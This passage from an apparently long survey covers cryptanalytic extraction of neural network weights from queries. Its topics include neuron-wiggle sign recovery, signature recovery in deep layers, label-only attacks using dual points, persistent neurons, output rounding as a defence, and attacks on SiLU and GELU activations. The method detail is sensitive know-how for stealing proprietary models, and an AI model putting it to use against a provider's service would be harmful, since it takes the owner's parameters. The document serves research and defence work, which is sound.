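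The layer's other neurons can make this comparison give the wrong answer. Suppose that together they change the output by 2 on the target neuron's active side and by −2 on the other. If the target neuron adds 3 on its active side, the changes are 5 and −2. The larger change is on the active side, so the answer is right. If it adds −3, the changes are −1 and −2, and the answer is wrong. When the contributions have opposite signs, the test is right only if the target neuron's is more than twice as large as the others' combined. The attacker therefore repeats the test at 200 critical points, where the later layers weight the contributions differently, and takes the majority answer. The share of points that agree with it is the *confidence*.

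The wiggle weakens gradually as independent directions are lost. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that, for random weights, having only d independent directions for n neurons multiplies the target neuron's contribution by √(d/n). With 68 directions and 256 neurons, about half of the contribution would remain.

Repeated tests are less useful in the last hidden layer, because its outgoing weights are the same at every input. A neuron with a small outgoing weight may lose the comparison every time. Here the attacker measures each outgoing weight cₖ from a second difference, which does not depend on the neuron's sign. Let eₖ be the neuron's input according to the recovered weights. Its output is ReLU(eₖ) if their sign is right and ReLU(−eₖ) if it is wrong, and by the identity above these differ by eₖ. The network's output is therefore

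f(x) = b + Σ cₖ · ReLU(−eₖ) + Σ sₖ · cₖ · eₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the sign is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attacker knows everything except b and the sₖ, so n + 1 random inputs give enough linear equations to find them.

### Eight layers of signs

The team tested these methods on a network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 52% of the test pictures correctly, which is typical for a fully connected network.

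| Hidden layers | Method | Wrong signs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Linear equations | 0 of 512 | 16 seconds per layer |
| 3 to 7 | Neuron wiggle | 3 of 1,280 | about 4 minutes per neuron |
| 8 | Last-layer equations | 0 of 256 | about 3 minutes |

The three wrong signs all had low confidence, and the team expected that using more critical points would correct them. The abstract's total of about 30 minutes assumes a 256-core computer that works on all of a layer's neurons at once. One core would need about 83 hours for the middle layers alone.

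The experiment assumed that every neuron's signature was already known. It recovered 2,048 signs, one bit for each hidden neuron, not the 1.2 million parameters. The claim that the attack extracts a network of this size therefore depends on the 2020 method supplying correct signatures in all eight layers, which nobody had shown it could do.

### Signatures turn out to be the bottleneck

In 2024, Foerster and colleagues ran signature and sign recovery together and found that signature recovery limited the attack. Liu and colleagues give the timings for a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on MNIST. The first layer took 2 hours 46 minutes and the second less than 8 minutes. In the fourth layer, Foerster's team had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons when they stopped after 36 hours. In the eighth, they recovered none in the same time, even though they assumed perfect knowledge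 of all the earlier layers.

Refining the weights to high precision took 33 times as long as finding the signatures and 17 times as long as finding the signs. The wiggle also did worse than expected on small networks. Confidence in the sign was low for many neurons, and testing more critical points did not raise it, so the team went back to trying all combinations of signs for neurons with a confidence below 0.75.

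Foerster and colleagues also concluded that some improvements reported in earlier work came from unfair comparisons. Some were between networks trained on standard benchmarks and networks trained on random data, and others were between networks of different sizes or depths.

### What goes wrong in deeper layers

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two flaws in signature recovery. One arises from the same loss of independent directions that limits the sign equations. To find a neuron's signature, the attacker must solve for one weight for each active neuron in the previous layer. If an earlier layer has fewer active neurons than that, there are too few independent equations, and many sets of weights fit them. The 2020 attack would then return a wrong signature. In the fourth layer of a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique answer.

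The remedy is to combine critical points. Suppose the true weights are (2, −1, 3), but at one point the previous layer's second and third outputs can only change together. The attacker learns that the first weight equals the sum of the other two, since 2 = −1 + 3. At another point the first and third outputs change together, so the attacker learns that their weights sum to −5 times the second. Setting the first weight to 1 gives

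w₂ + w₃ = 1

1 + w₃ = −5w₂

and the solution is w₂ = −0.5 and w₃ = 1.5, which is correct up to scale. With so few equations, two points from different neurons would also have produced an answer. The attack therefore combines two points only when there are more equations than unknowns, because a solution is then very unlikely to exist unless both points belong to the same neuron. This made at least 90% of the fourth layer's critical points usable.

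The other flaw is the 2020 attack's assumption that only neurons in the target layer give the same ratios at several critical points. A deeper neuron also gives matching ratios at two points if the same neurons are on in all the layers between. A layer of eight neurons has at most 256 on-off patterns, so this happens often enough to fill the results with false neurons.

To filter out critical points from deeper layers, the attacker uses the layers already recovered to predict, for each point, about 100 other places where the same neuron should switch. If no switch occurs at one of these places, the boundary has bent at a neuron the attacker hasn't recovered yet, so the point comes from a deeper layer. This test misses many deeper points, so the attack also discards groups that contain few points, lack many weights or match points it has already rejected.

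False neurons become rarer as layers widen. In the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, only three of the 189 groups with more than two points were false. Those three had at most four points each, while 157 of the 189 had at least 20. The difficulty in wide networks is the time needed to combine points, which grows much faster than the number of points.

Liu and colleagues also combined two of the sign methods. If the wiggle shows with high confidence that a neuron is off at x, the attacker can remove it from the linear equations, because it has no effect on the output there. With 68 independent equations for 256 neurons, removing 188 neurons would make the system solvable. In tests on the CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons per layer, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong and the combined method got none wrong. These tests again assumed correct weights in all preceding layers.

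### The first end-to-end extractions

With these changes, the team ran the whole attack from queries alone, using each layer's recovered weights to attack the next layer. All three targets had eight hidden layers.

| | CIFAR-10, 8 neurons per layer | MNIST, 8 neurons per layer | MNIST, 16 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers completed | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Weights recovered | 99.90% | 99.68% | attack stopped |
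| Inputs unaffected by missing weights | 73% | 75% | attack stopped |
| Queries | about 930 million | about 300 million | attack stopped |
| Time | 19.5 hours | 1.8 hours | attack stopped |

On the third network, the attack found only 12 of the seventh layer's 16 signatures, and not precisely enough to continue. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct earlier layers, it recovered at least 93% of the weights in each deeper layer. They regard accumulated rounding errors as the main limit on end-to-end extraction.

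The overall percentages of recovered weights overstate how well the attack works on deeper layers, because they depend mostly on the first layer. In the smaller MNIST network, 93% of the 6,728 weights lead into the first hidden layer. The percentages also leave out weights that never affect the output in the region tested, which is reasonable. Of the remaining weights in the network's last four hidden layers, the attack recovered between 85% and 93%.

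A few missing weights can affect many inputs, so Liu and colleagues also measured *coverage*, the share of inputs for which no missing weight matters. On about three quarters of inputs, the copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the target's for the CIFAR-10 network and within 0.003% for the MNIST network. The inputs were random points with every coordinate between −1,000 and 1,000, so these figures don't show how often the copies would agree with their targets on pictures.

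More queries recover some of the missing weights, but not all. If an earlier neuron is off at every critical point of a later one, the attacker learns nothing about the weight between them, even though that weight may affect the output on other inputs where both neurons are on. One such weight in the smaller MNIST network affects the output on 11% of inputs. In separate tests of each layer, doubling the number of critical points raised that network's coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8%. The 16-neuron network had no such weights, and its coverage rose from 71.4% to 79.5%.

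This is much stronger evidence about depth than about width. A layer of eight neurons has only 256 possible sign combinations, so the complete extractions did not need a polynomial-time sign method. They also took many queries, about 44,000 per weight for the smaller MNIST network, compared with about 90 for the 4,020-weight network in the 2020 experiments. Nobody has yet extracted, end to end, a network with both eight layers and 256 neurons per layer.

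### Using every output at once

Since numerical error now limits the attack, better measurements could help it reach deeper layers. Most of this work uses only one output, even when the network returns ten. Abad and colleagues instead compare the full table of slopes on either side of a critical point, with one row per output and one column per input.

Suppose a neuron with incoming weights 3 and 4 feeds two outputs with weights 2 and −1. When it switches on, the slopes change by

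| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Output 2 | −3 | −4 |

Each row is a multiple of (3, 4), so each output provides a separate measurement of the same signature. With rounding errors, the rows are no longer exact multiples of the same vector, so Abad and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the direction that fits them best. This requires no extra queries, because each answer already contains all the outputs.

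The columns are multiples of (2, −1), the neuron's outgoing weights. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, these weights are part of the network's final weight matrix, which suggests attacking the network from both ends. Abad and colleagues explain that this doesn't work yet because the columns generally don't determine the final biases or the signs, and the attacker can't be sure which layer a column comes from.

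Their experiments tested only signature estimation, on networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons and with the critical points already located. The gain was clearest with 32-bit arithmetic. Whether it would help an end-to-end attack recover more layers has not yet been tested.

### Rounding as a defence

Rounding the outputs is the obvious defence against an attack that depends on tiny differences between them. Tramèr and colleagues tried this against their equation-solving attack in 2016. Rounding the probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels.

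The critical-point attack is much more sensitive to rounding. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded each output to the nearest multiple of 2⁻³¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This stopped the original attack completely and changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion on average.

The defence works because the attacker's queries are so close together. Rounding to multiples of s can shift each output by up to s/2, so a slope calculated from two queries a distance L apart can be wrong by up to s/L. With s = 2⁻³¹, the error can reach 0.05 for queries 10⁻⁸ apart, but is at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ for queries 0.01 apart. An attacker can therefore take larger steps, and Noman and colleagues' own counter-attack widens the interval while a test indicates that the network is still linear across it.

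The same formula gives the spacing needed to measure a slope to within 0.001:

| Outputs rounded to multiples of | Spacing needed |
|---|---|
| 2⁻³¹ | 0.0000005 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 |

The rounding needed to stop this attacker depends on how far the input can move before another neuron switches. If a line of length 2 crosses 100 activation boundaries, the stretches between them average about 0.02. Over that distance, rounding outputs to three decimal places leaves an error of up to 0.05 in the slope, which may be too large for the attacker to recover the deeper layers. A network with fewer neurons generally has longer linear stretches and would need coarser rounding, so no fixed number of decimal places is safe for every network.

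A provider could also change how it trains the network and leave the outputs unrounded. Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed this in *Train to Defend* and described it as the first defence against this family of attacks. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) has since reported an attack that defeats it.

The most extreme rounding leaves only the label of the winning class. An attacker may still be able to recover the weights, but has to work from the decision boundary instead of measuring slopes.

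## Reading weights off the decision boundary when only labels are visible

An attacker who sees only labels can still recover a network's weights by tracing the decision boundary, where the label changes, closely enough to find its bends. The boundary bends only where a neuron switches, so the attacker can work back from the bends to the weights. Researchers long regarded returning only the label as a defence against such recovery. The attacks described so far measure slopes, but a label stays the same across a whole region of inputs and then changes abruptly, so an attacker who crosses an activation boundary usually sees no change. The output softmax doesn't affect the boundary attack, because it preserves the order of the logits and so never changes which class ranks first.

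### Finding and following the boundary

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two classes, A and B. The label depends only on the gap between the two logits. Suppose the gap is

g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 1)

and the network answers A when g is positive and B when it is negative. For x₁ below 1 the neuron is off, and the decision boundary is the flat line x₂ = 0. Above 1 the neuron is on, and the boundary rises along x₂ = 2x₁ − 2, with a slope of 2. The attacker knows none of this and sees only the letters A and B.

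The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels, say (0, 2), labeled A, and (0, −1), labeled B. The boundary must pass between them. The midpoint (0, 0.5) is an A, so the boundary is below it. The next midpoint, (0, −0.25), is a B, so the boundary is above that. This bisection halves the interval with each query, so 50 labels of one bit each narrow it to a width of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

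A second bisection along x₁ = 0.5 finds the boundary at (0.5, 0). The attacker then extends the straight line through the two points and tests it by querying just above and just below. At x₁ = 0.9 the labels are A above and B below, so the boundary still follows the line. At x₁ = 1.5 both labels are B, so the boundary has left the line somewhere between x₁ = 0.9 and x₁ = 1.5. Two more bisections find the boundary at (1.5, 1) and (2, 2). The line through these points meets the old one at (1, 0), where the boundary bends.

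In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues use the term *dual point* for an input that lies on both a decision boundary and a neuron's activation boundary. Some other papers call it an intersection point.

The attacker also needs the *normal* on each side of the bend, which is the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. From (1.5, 1), a step of 0.1 along x₁ leaves the boundary, and bisection along x₂ shows that a further step of 0.2 returns to it. The boundary therefore runs in the direction (0.1, 0.2), and its normal is (−2, 1). To the left of the bend the boundary is flat and its normal is (0, 1). The two differ by

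(−2, 1) − (0, 1) = −2 · (1, 0)

which is a multiple of (1, 0), the neuron's weight vector. Only this neuron switches at the bend, so only its contribution to the slopes of g changes there.

Finding a normal takes many queries when the network has many inputs, because the attacker needs one bisection for every input but one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so at 50 queries per bisection, one normal takes about 150,000 queries, and each dual point has two normals.

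### Why one bend is not enough

The subtraction above worked only because we chose convenient lengths for the normals. We can recover a normal's direction from labels, but not its length, so (−4, 2) describes the right-hand piece of the boundary just as well as (−2, 1). Subtracting (0, 1) from (−4, 2) gives (−4, 1), which points in the wrong direction.

A single bend does show that the weight vector is some combination of the two normals. Suppose the network has a third input, and the normals at one bend are (0, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 1). Every combination of them has the form (p, 0, q), so the neuron's second weight must be zero, but the ratio of the other two could be anything. At another bend of the same neuron, where other neurons are in different states, the normals might be (0, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, 1), whose combinations have the form (p, q, q). Only multiples of (1, 0, 0) have both forms,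 so the weight vector must be one of them.

Carlini and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of the boundaries. With three inputs, the dual points around a bend form a line, like the crease in a folded sheet of paper. The neuron's activation boundary is a plane that contains this line but could be at any angle around it. A second crease from the same neuron determines the angle.

With four or more inputs, the attacker can also use the comparison to determine whether two bends belong to the same neuron. The normals at each bend span a plane of possible weight vectors, and two unrelated planes through the origin almost never share a direction. If the planes for two bends do share one, the attacker concludes that a single first-layer neuron caused both bends and that the shared direction is its signature. The attacker can then solve for the bias, because the neuron's input is zero at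 a dual point.

For deeper layers, the attacker passes the dual points through the layers already recovered and makes the same comparison there. Neurons that are off hide some of the weights, as they do when logits are visible, so the attacker usually has to combine more than two bends. The number of bends needed grows with the logarithm of the layer's width if neurons are on about as often as they are off.

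### What labels can never settle

Label queries cannot distinguish two networks whose logits differ only by a common positive factor, because both networks return the same label for every input. The same is true if the logits differ by an added amount that is the same for every class, even if that amount varies between inputs. For example, if a network's logits for some input are 4 and 2, multiplying both by ten or adding 100 to both leaves the first class ahead.

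An attacker who sees only labels cannot learn how confident the target is, as with the two-class linear models in the first section. For example, multiplying a model's logits by ten can raise the top class's probability from 0.88 to 0.999999998 without changing the label.

A neuron that does not affect the decision boundary also cannot be recovered. Carlini and colleagues expect such neurons to be rare in normally trained networks, though someone could deliberately build a network with them.

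### From four neurons to 832

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, Asiacrypt 2024) presented the first attack to recover weights from labels alone. It handles only networks with a single output, where the label indicates whether that output is positive. For each pattern of on and off neurons, the output is a linear function of the input, which the attack recovers up to scale from points on the decision boundary. Chen's team showed that the functions for n + 1 well-chosen patterns contain all the information about the weights of a network with n neurons. The attack builds many candidate networks and discards those whose linear functions do not match the target's. Because the labels do not reveal the scale, a copy counts as a success if its output is a fixed positive multiple of the original's.

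The computation grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, this is about 17 million steps for four neurons and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten. The paper's estimated query count also contains a factor of 2ⁿ, although Carlini and colleagues later described the count as polynomial.

Chen and colleagues report extracting networks with up to 100,000 parameters, as many as the largest network in the 2020 experiments, within several hours on one processor core. But according to Carlini and colleagues, these networks had at most four neurons, so nearly all of their parameters must come from a very large number of inputs.

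At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented an attack that handles any number of classes and, they argued, runs in polynomial time. It groups dual points by neuron as described above and adds a new method for finding signs. The new method measures distances because the polynomial-time neuron wiggle needs visible logits.

From a dual point, the attacker moves along the decision boundary in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a neuron in a later layer. The distance should be shorter on the target neuron's active side, because there the target neuron helps change the later neurons' inputs, so one of them switches sooner. Suppose the nearest later neuron on each side switches once its input has changed by 6. If the input changes by 2 per unit of distance on the inactive side and by 3 on the active side, the next bend is 3 units away on the inactive side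 and 2 on the active side.

Other neurons in the target's layer can distort this comparison, so the attacker takes a vote over many dual points. The attacker must exclude bends from the target's own layer and earlier ones, and can do so because it already knows where those neurons switch. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 100 dual points if 65% of the votes are right, and about 1,000 if only 55% are.

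The team tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, three of 256 neurons and one of 64. The classifier has 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters in total. In the abstract, the team claims to have extracted nearly a million parameters, but the experiments tested the steps of the attack separately and used access to the model's internals.

| Step | What the experiment did |
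|---|---|
| Finding dual points and normals | Computed gradients from the model itself instead of bisecting on labels |
| Grouping dual points by neuron | Left this step's running time out and checked separately that the method works |
| Recovering signatures | Usually reached 18 or more bits of precision in about 16 hours, with all earlier layers assumed perfect |
| Recovering signs | Got all 832 right in about 8.5 hours, with dual points and normals supplied |
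| Running everything from labels alone | Left to future work |

These results are good evidence that the geometry works in a trained network of realistic width, but they don't establish how many queries or how much computing an attack from labels alone would take. A few thousand dual points were enough for the first layer, but later layers could need millions, because some neurons were almost never on. Finding the two normals at each point takes 300,000 queries, so a million dual points would take 300 billion. Comparing every pair of a million points would also have taken weeks of computing, which is why the team left the grouping out. The parameter count again makes the result look stronger than it is, since 84% of the parameters are weights into the first hidden layer, where recovery is easiest.

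### Neurons that never switch

The polynomial-time claim assumes that the attacker can find dual points for every neuron without too many queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this assumption becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper. A neuron bends the decision boundary only where it switches on or off, and some neurons in trained networks rarely switch. They call a neuron *persistent* if it is on for practically every input the attacker tries, and *dead* if it is off for practically every one. If a neuron turns off for only one input in a trillion, an attacker with a billion queries will almost certainly never see it turn off.

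To find out how common such neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, five on MNIST digits and five on a similar set of clothing pictures. Average test accuracies were 94.7% and 84.8%, respectively. They then measured how often each neuron was on for random inputs. In each layer, they recorded how often the neuron least often on was on, and how often the neuron least often off was off. Both frequencies fell roughly exponentially with depth. They also collected a million dual points and found that the number belonging to each neuron was closely proportional to the chance that two random inputs would put that neuron in different states. An attacker searching in this way would therefore need exponentially more queries to find the rarest bends in deeper layers.

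A missed dead neuron does little harm, because its output is zero anyway. A persistent neuron passes its value on to the next layer at every input, and leaving it out distorts the weights recovered there. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights of 2, −1 and 3, and its third input comes from a persistent neuron that the attacker has missed. Along this neuron's activation boundary, changes in its three inputs must cancel:

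2Δh₁ − Δh₂ + 3Δh₃ = 0

The changes (1, 2, 0) satisfy this equation, and an attacker who doesn't know about h₃ would infer weights in the ratio 2 : −1. The changes (1, 5, 1) also satisfy it, but give a ratio of 5 : −1. No pair of weights fits both, so the attacker settles on an incorrect compromise.

Collecting more dual points does not remove this error. Ito and colleagues omitted one persistent neuron from the ninth layer and then recovered neurons in the tenth. The error in the direction of the recovered weights fell at first as they used more dual points, then levelled off. Their error measure also shrank as the number of neurons per layer, d, increased, at a rate between 1/d and 1/d^1.5, but an attacker cannot choose the target's width.

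"Exponential" here describes a measured trend, not a theorem. The frequencies depend on the input distribution, and an attacker could try a different one. The networks were also much deeper than the 832-neuron target, and the team that recovered signs from logits in eight hidden layers reported finding no persistent neurons in its network. The objection is strong against the claim about growth with depth, but it matters less for the shallower networks in the extraction experiments.

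The same paper offers a way around the problem, called *cross-layer extraction*. A neuron that is always on never has its value cut to zero, so its ReLU does nothing and the neuron is just a linear function. The attacker can look for its weights inside those of the next layer. Suppose the persistent neuron computes p = a + 2b + 7, where a and b are outputs of the layer before it. A neuron in the next layer receives p and another value, h:

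3h + 2p − 20 = 3h + 2a + 4b − 6

This second neuron does switch, so the attacker can find its bends. Treating h, a and b as its inputs, the attacker recovers weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 4. The last two are in the ratio 1 : 2, which is the persistent neuron's signature. The persistent neuron's bias of 7 has merged with the −20. The attacker cannot separate the two but does not need to, because the copy leaves out the persistent neuron's ReLU.

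If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker always sees their weights mixed together. The attacker can then recover only the set of all possible combinations of those weights, and only if the next layer has at least as many neurons as there are persistent ones. That set is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour while the persistent neurons stay on.

Ito and colleagues tested the method on MNIST networks whose fourth layer contained 1, 2 or 13 persistent neurons. The method found the right number each time and recovered the set of combinations to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. Grouping the dual points is harder than before, because pairs are no longer reliable and the attacker has to start with groups of three or four.

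Whether extraction from labels takes polynomial time depends partly on the goal. To match the target on every input, the attacker must learn what happens when a persistent neuron turns off, which may take exponentially many queries. The attacker can ignore this event if the copy may differ from the target on a tiny share of inputs. If each of m persistent or dead neurons leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is right on at least 1 − mε of inputs. But this guarantee assumes that the attacker has located the dual points without error. Ito and colleagues describe both their own attack and the original as entirely theoretical in this respect, because in practice numerical errors build up from layer to layer.

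### Faster grouping

Work in 2026 dealt with the steps that the 832-neuron experiment had left out, starting with how to group dual points by neuron. The original test for whether two dual points belong to the same neuron calculates the rank (the number of independent directions) of about 2d vectors, where d is the width of the layer's input. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that the four normals are enough. If two bends share a neuron, their planes of possible weight vectors share a direction, so the four normals span three dimensions instead of four.

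A second method from the same paper avoids testing most pairs. It calculates one vector from each dual point that should be nearly parallel to the neuron's weight vector, and the expected error shrinks as the layer gets wider. Two dual points from the same neuron therefore give nearly parallel vectors, which is quick to check. This method grouped 2,000 dual points in about a minute, while the original method took about 847 hours.

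Chen and colleagues then recovered signatures using only labels from an MNIST network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons.

| Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 64 | 21 million | about 3 minutes |
| 2 | all 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours |

The second layer has 4,096 weights, so it took about 440,000 queries per weight. With access to the numerical output, the 2020 attack needed about 90 per weight for a network of similar size. At the price Amazon charged in the 2016 experiments, 1.8 billion queries would cost nearly $200,000.

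The team also attacked the 832-neuron architecture, recovering the first layer and 238 of the 256 signatures in the second. They used the model's own gradients to find the dual points, so the attack relied only partly on labels. They estimate that the original grouping method would have needed more than 800,000 hours (over 90 years) for the first layer alone.

### Signs from the normals

Finding signs by walking along the boundary is also difficult in practice, because the attacker has to notice each bend, avoid stepping over two at once and measure a new normal whenever an earlier neuron switches. Two newer methods avoid the walk by using the normals the attacker has already measured on either side of the dual point.

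The two-input example shows why this works. The neuron's signature is (1, 0), and the normals are (0, 1) on the left and (−2, 1) on the right. The left normal is perpendicular to the signature, while the right one has a large component along it. The neuron's weights contribute to the normal only when the neuron is on, so it must be active on the right.

In a real network, the other active neurons contribute to both normals, and some of their weight vectors point partly in the same direction as the target's. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) therefore compares many dual points, calculating for each one the cosine of the angle between the signature and the normal on each side. On the inactive side, the cosines should cluster around zero, because unrelated directions in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.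 On the active side, the neuron's own contribution spreads them out.

This simple version failed in deeper layers of trained networks because the earlier layers stretch some directions and shrink others, and the weights within a layer tend to point in similar directions. After correcting for both effects, Ito and colleagues got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five of an MNIST network with 128 neurons per layer, not counting persistent and dead neurons. They used 50 dual points per neuron and needed no extra queries.

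*Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same extra contribution in a different statistical test and compares that test with walking along the boundary. In the third to seventh layers of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, about 53% of the votes from walking were right, barely better than guessing, compared with about 70% for the new test.

Walking also got some signs wrong when the vote looked fairly clear. In the seventh layer it got 9 of the 64 signs wrong, and one of these errors ranked 20th in confidence. To correct the errors by trial, an attacker would have to test every combination of the 45 signs ranked 20th or lower, or about 35 trillion. With the new test, the most confident error ranked 60th, which leaves 32 combinations.

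Some of the network's other layers would still need more guesses than this, so Tang and colleagues combined their test with linear equations for the signs. Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025), in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, had developed a version of these equations that needs only labels. According to Tang and colleagues, this version typically works only for the first hidden layer, because deeper layers provide too few independent equations. As in the attack on logits, removing neurons that are almost certainly off can make the equations solvable. Tang and colleagues extended the equations and used them with each kind of vote.

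| Network | Signs right, with the new test | Signs right, with walking |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight hidden layers of 64 neurons | 512 of 512 | 469 of 512 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers of 96 neurons and one of 32 | 320 of 320 | 296 of 320 |

Walking had the advantage of 1,000 dual points per neuron, while the new test had 200. Both methods received correct signatures and correct earlier layers. For the CIFAR-10 network, the team calculated the normals from the model's parameters and only estimated the number of queries. For the MNIST network, they counted the actual label queries, which came to about 440 million with the new test.

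### The first end-to-end runs

An updated version of the paper on the 832-neuron experiment adds a run that uses only labels from start to finish. But the target is an artificial network whose weights were not trained on data, and Ito and colleagues say that its special structure makes the signs easier to recover.

Ito and colleagues report what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and came from training on MNIST or the clothing pictures. (For convolutional networks, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) also describe an end-to-end attack that needs only labels.)

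Joining the steps together exposed problems that had not appeared when they were tested separately. In deeper layers, bends from different neurons can pass the test for belonging to the same neuron and produce a false signature. Working from labels adds a second source of false signatures, because several dual points may lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary as it appears from a middle layer, and the attack can mistake that piece's normal for a neuron's weights. To reject false signatures of both kinds, the attack checks whether the decision boundary bends where the supposed neuron should switch. When weights are missing, it searches for more dual points, then uses cross-layer extraction for the weights it still can't find. It also corrects wrong signs by checking them against the normals it has already measured.

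The attack recovered every neuron except the dead or almost dead ones. For every network tested, the copy gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs, which were noise rather than pictures. That agreement is much weaker than the near-perfect numerical match that attackers achieved on small networks with visible outputs. The largest target had 96 hidden neurons, about a ninth as many as the network whose signatures and signs Carlini's team had recovered with access to its internals.

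## Smooth activations, convolutional layers and unknown architectures

The attacks described so far target fully connected ReLU networks, and most assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers. Many real models meet neither condition. Language models mostly use smooth activations, image classifiers often use convolution and pooling, and a company that hides its weights will usually hide the architecture too. Researchers have overcome each obstacle, though mostly one at a time and under laboratory conditions.

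### Why a smooth activation has no kink

The two most common smooth activations, SiLU and GELU, are softened versions of ReLU:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z. Far from zero, both functions nearly equal ReLU. For example, SiLU(10) is 9.9995 and SiLU(−10) is −0.0005. Near zero, they curve gradually from one almost straight piece to the other.

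This curve weakens the signal that the 2020 attack measures. If a ReLU neuron's input is zero and the attacker steps h to either side, the second difference is h. For SiLU it is h · tanh(h/2), which is about h²/2 when h is small. With h = 0.001, the signal is 0.001 for ReLU and about 0.0000005 for SiLU.

A worse problem is that the other neurons, which cancel out of the second difference in a ReLU network, no longer cancel. A SiLU neuron whose input is 2 still has a second derivative of 0.05, a tenth of its value at zero. Every neuron contributes a little everywhere, so no input isolates a single one. This is why Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov regarded ReLU as the one assumption their attack could not do without.

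### Activations that keep a corner

Some alternatives to ReLU, such as PReLU, still have a kink. PReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a factor a, learned in training. Its slope changes by 1 − a at zero, so the attacker can still find the kink but must also work out a. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) recovered such networks from their raw outputs, and also when the service returned only the few highest probabilities. Their end-to-end tests included networks trained on MNIST.

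Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, extended the PReLU attack to the hard-label setting. They also attacked networks with four other activations, using both raw outputs and labels. Leaky ReLU, HardTanh and the step function consist of straight pieces, while ELU is exponential for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. In its usual form, ELU has no kink at zero, but its second derivative drops from 1 to 0 there. Qi and colleagues also discuss whether mixing several activations in one network would make it harder to extract. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, extended the hard-label attack on PReLU to networks whose layers get wider.

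### Comparing the straight parts

GELU and SiLU have no corners, so Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, use their nearly straight parts instead. The attack applies to activations that become almost linear outside a narrow range, including GELU, SiLU, SELU and sigmoid.

The one-neuron network from the second section shows the idea if we replace its ReLU with SiLU:

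f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · SiLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5)

At (1, 0.5) the neuron's input is 0. Four units to the left along x₁, the input is −12, and both slopes of f are within 0.001 of zero. Four units to the right, the input is 12, and the slopes are within 0.001 of 6 and 8. Subtracting the left slopes from the right ones gives about (6, 8), so the signature is 3 : 4, as it is for ReLU. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the neuron switches, but must be able to cross its curved range without entering another neuron's.

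The attack combines this comparison of neighbouring linear zones with higher-order derivatives, which measure how the output curves. Asselineau and colleagues report that it recovers both weights and biases, and that the signatures are easier to recover for several activations than for ReLU. It can also identify the activation function when the attacker doesn't know it.

With SiLU, unlike ReLU, the length of the weight vector affects the outputs in a way the next layer can't offset, because larger weights make the curved range narrower. The sign problem remains because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, and the same identity holds for ReLU and GELU.

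### Curvature as a fingerprint

Another approach measures the combined curvature of all the neurons and then separates it into each neuron's contribution. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) applies this approach to the feed-forward networks in a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens (or image patches), and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward networks hold a large share of a transformer's weights. In its simpler form, a feed-forward network is an ordinary network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation φ.

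Any one of its outputs, apart from a constant, has the form

s(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ contains the incoming weights of hidden unit j and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. Differentiating twice gives the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives for every pair of inputs:

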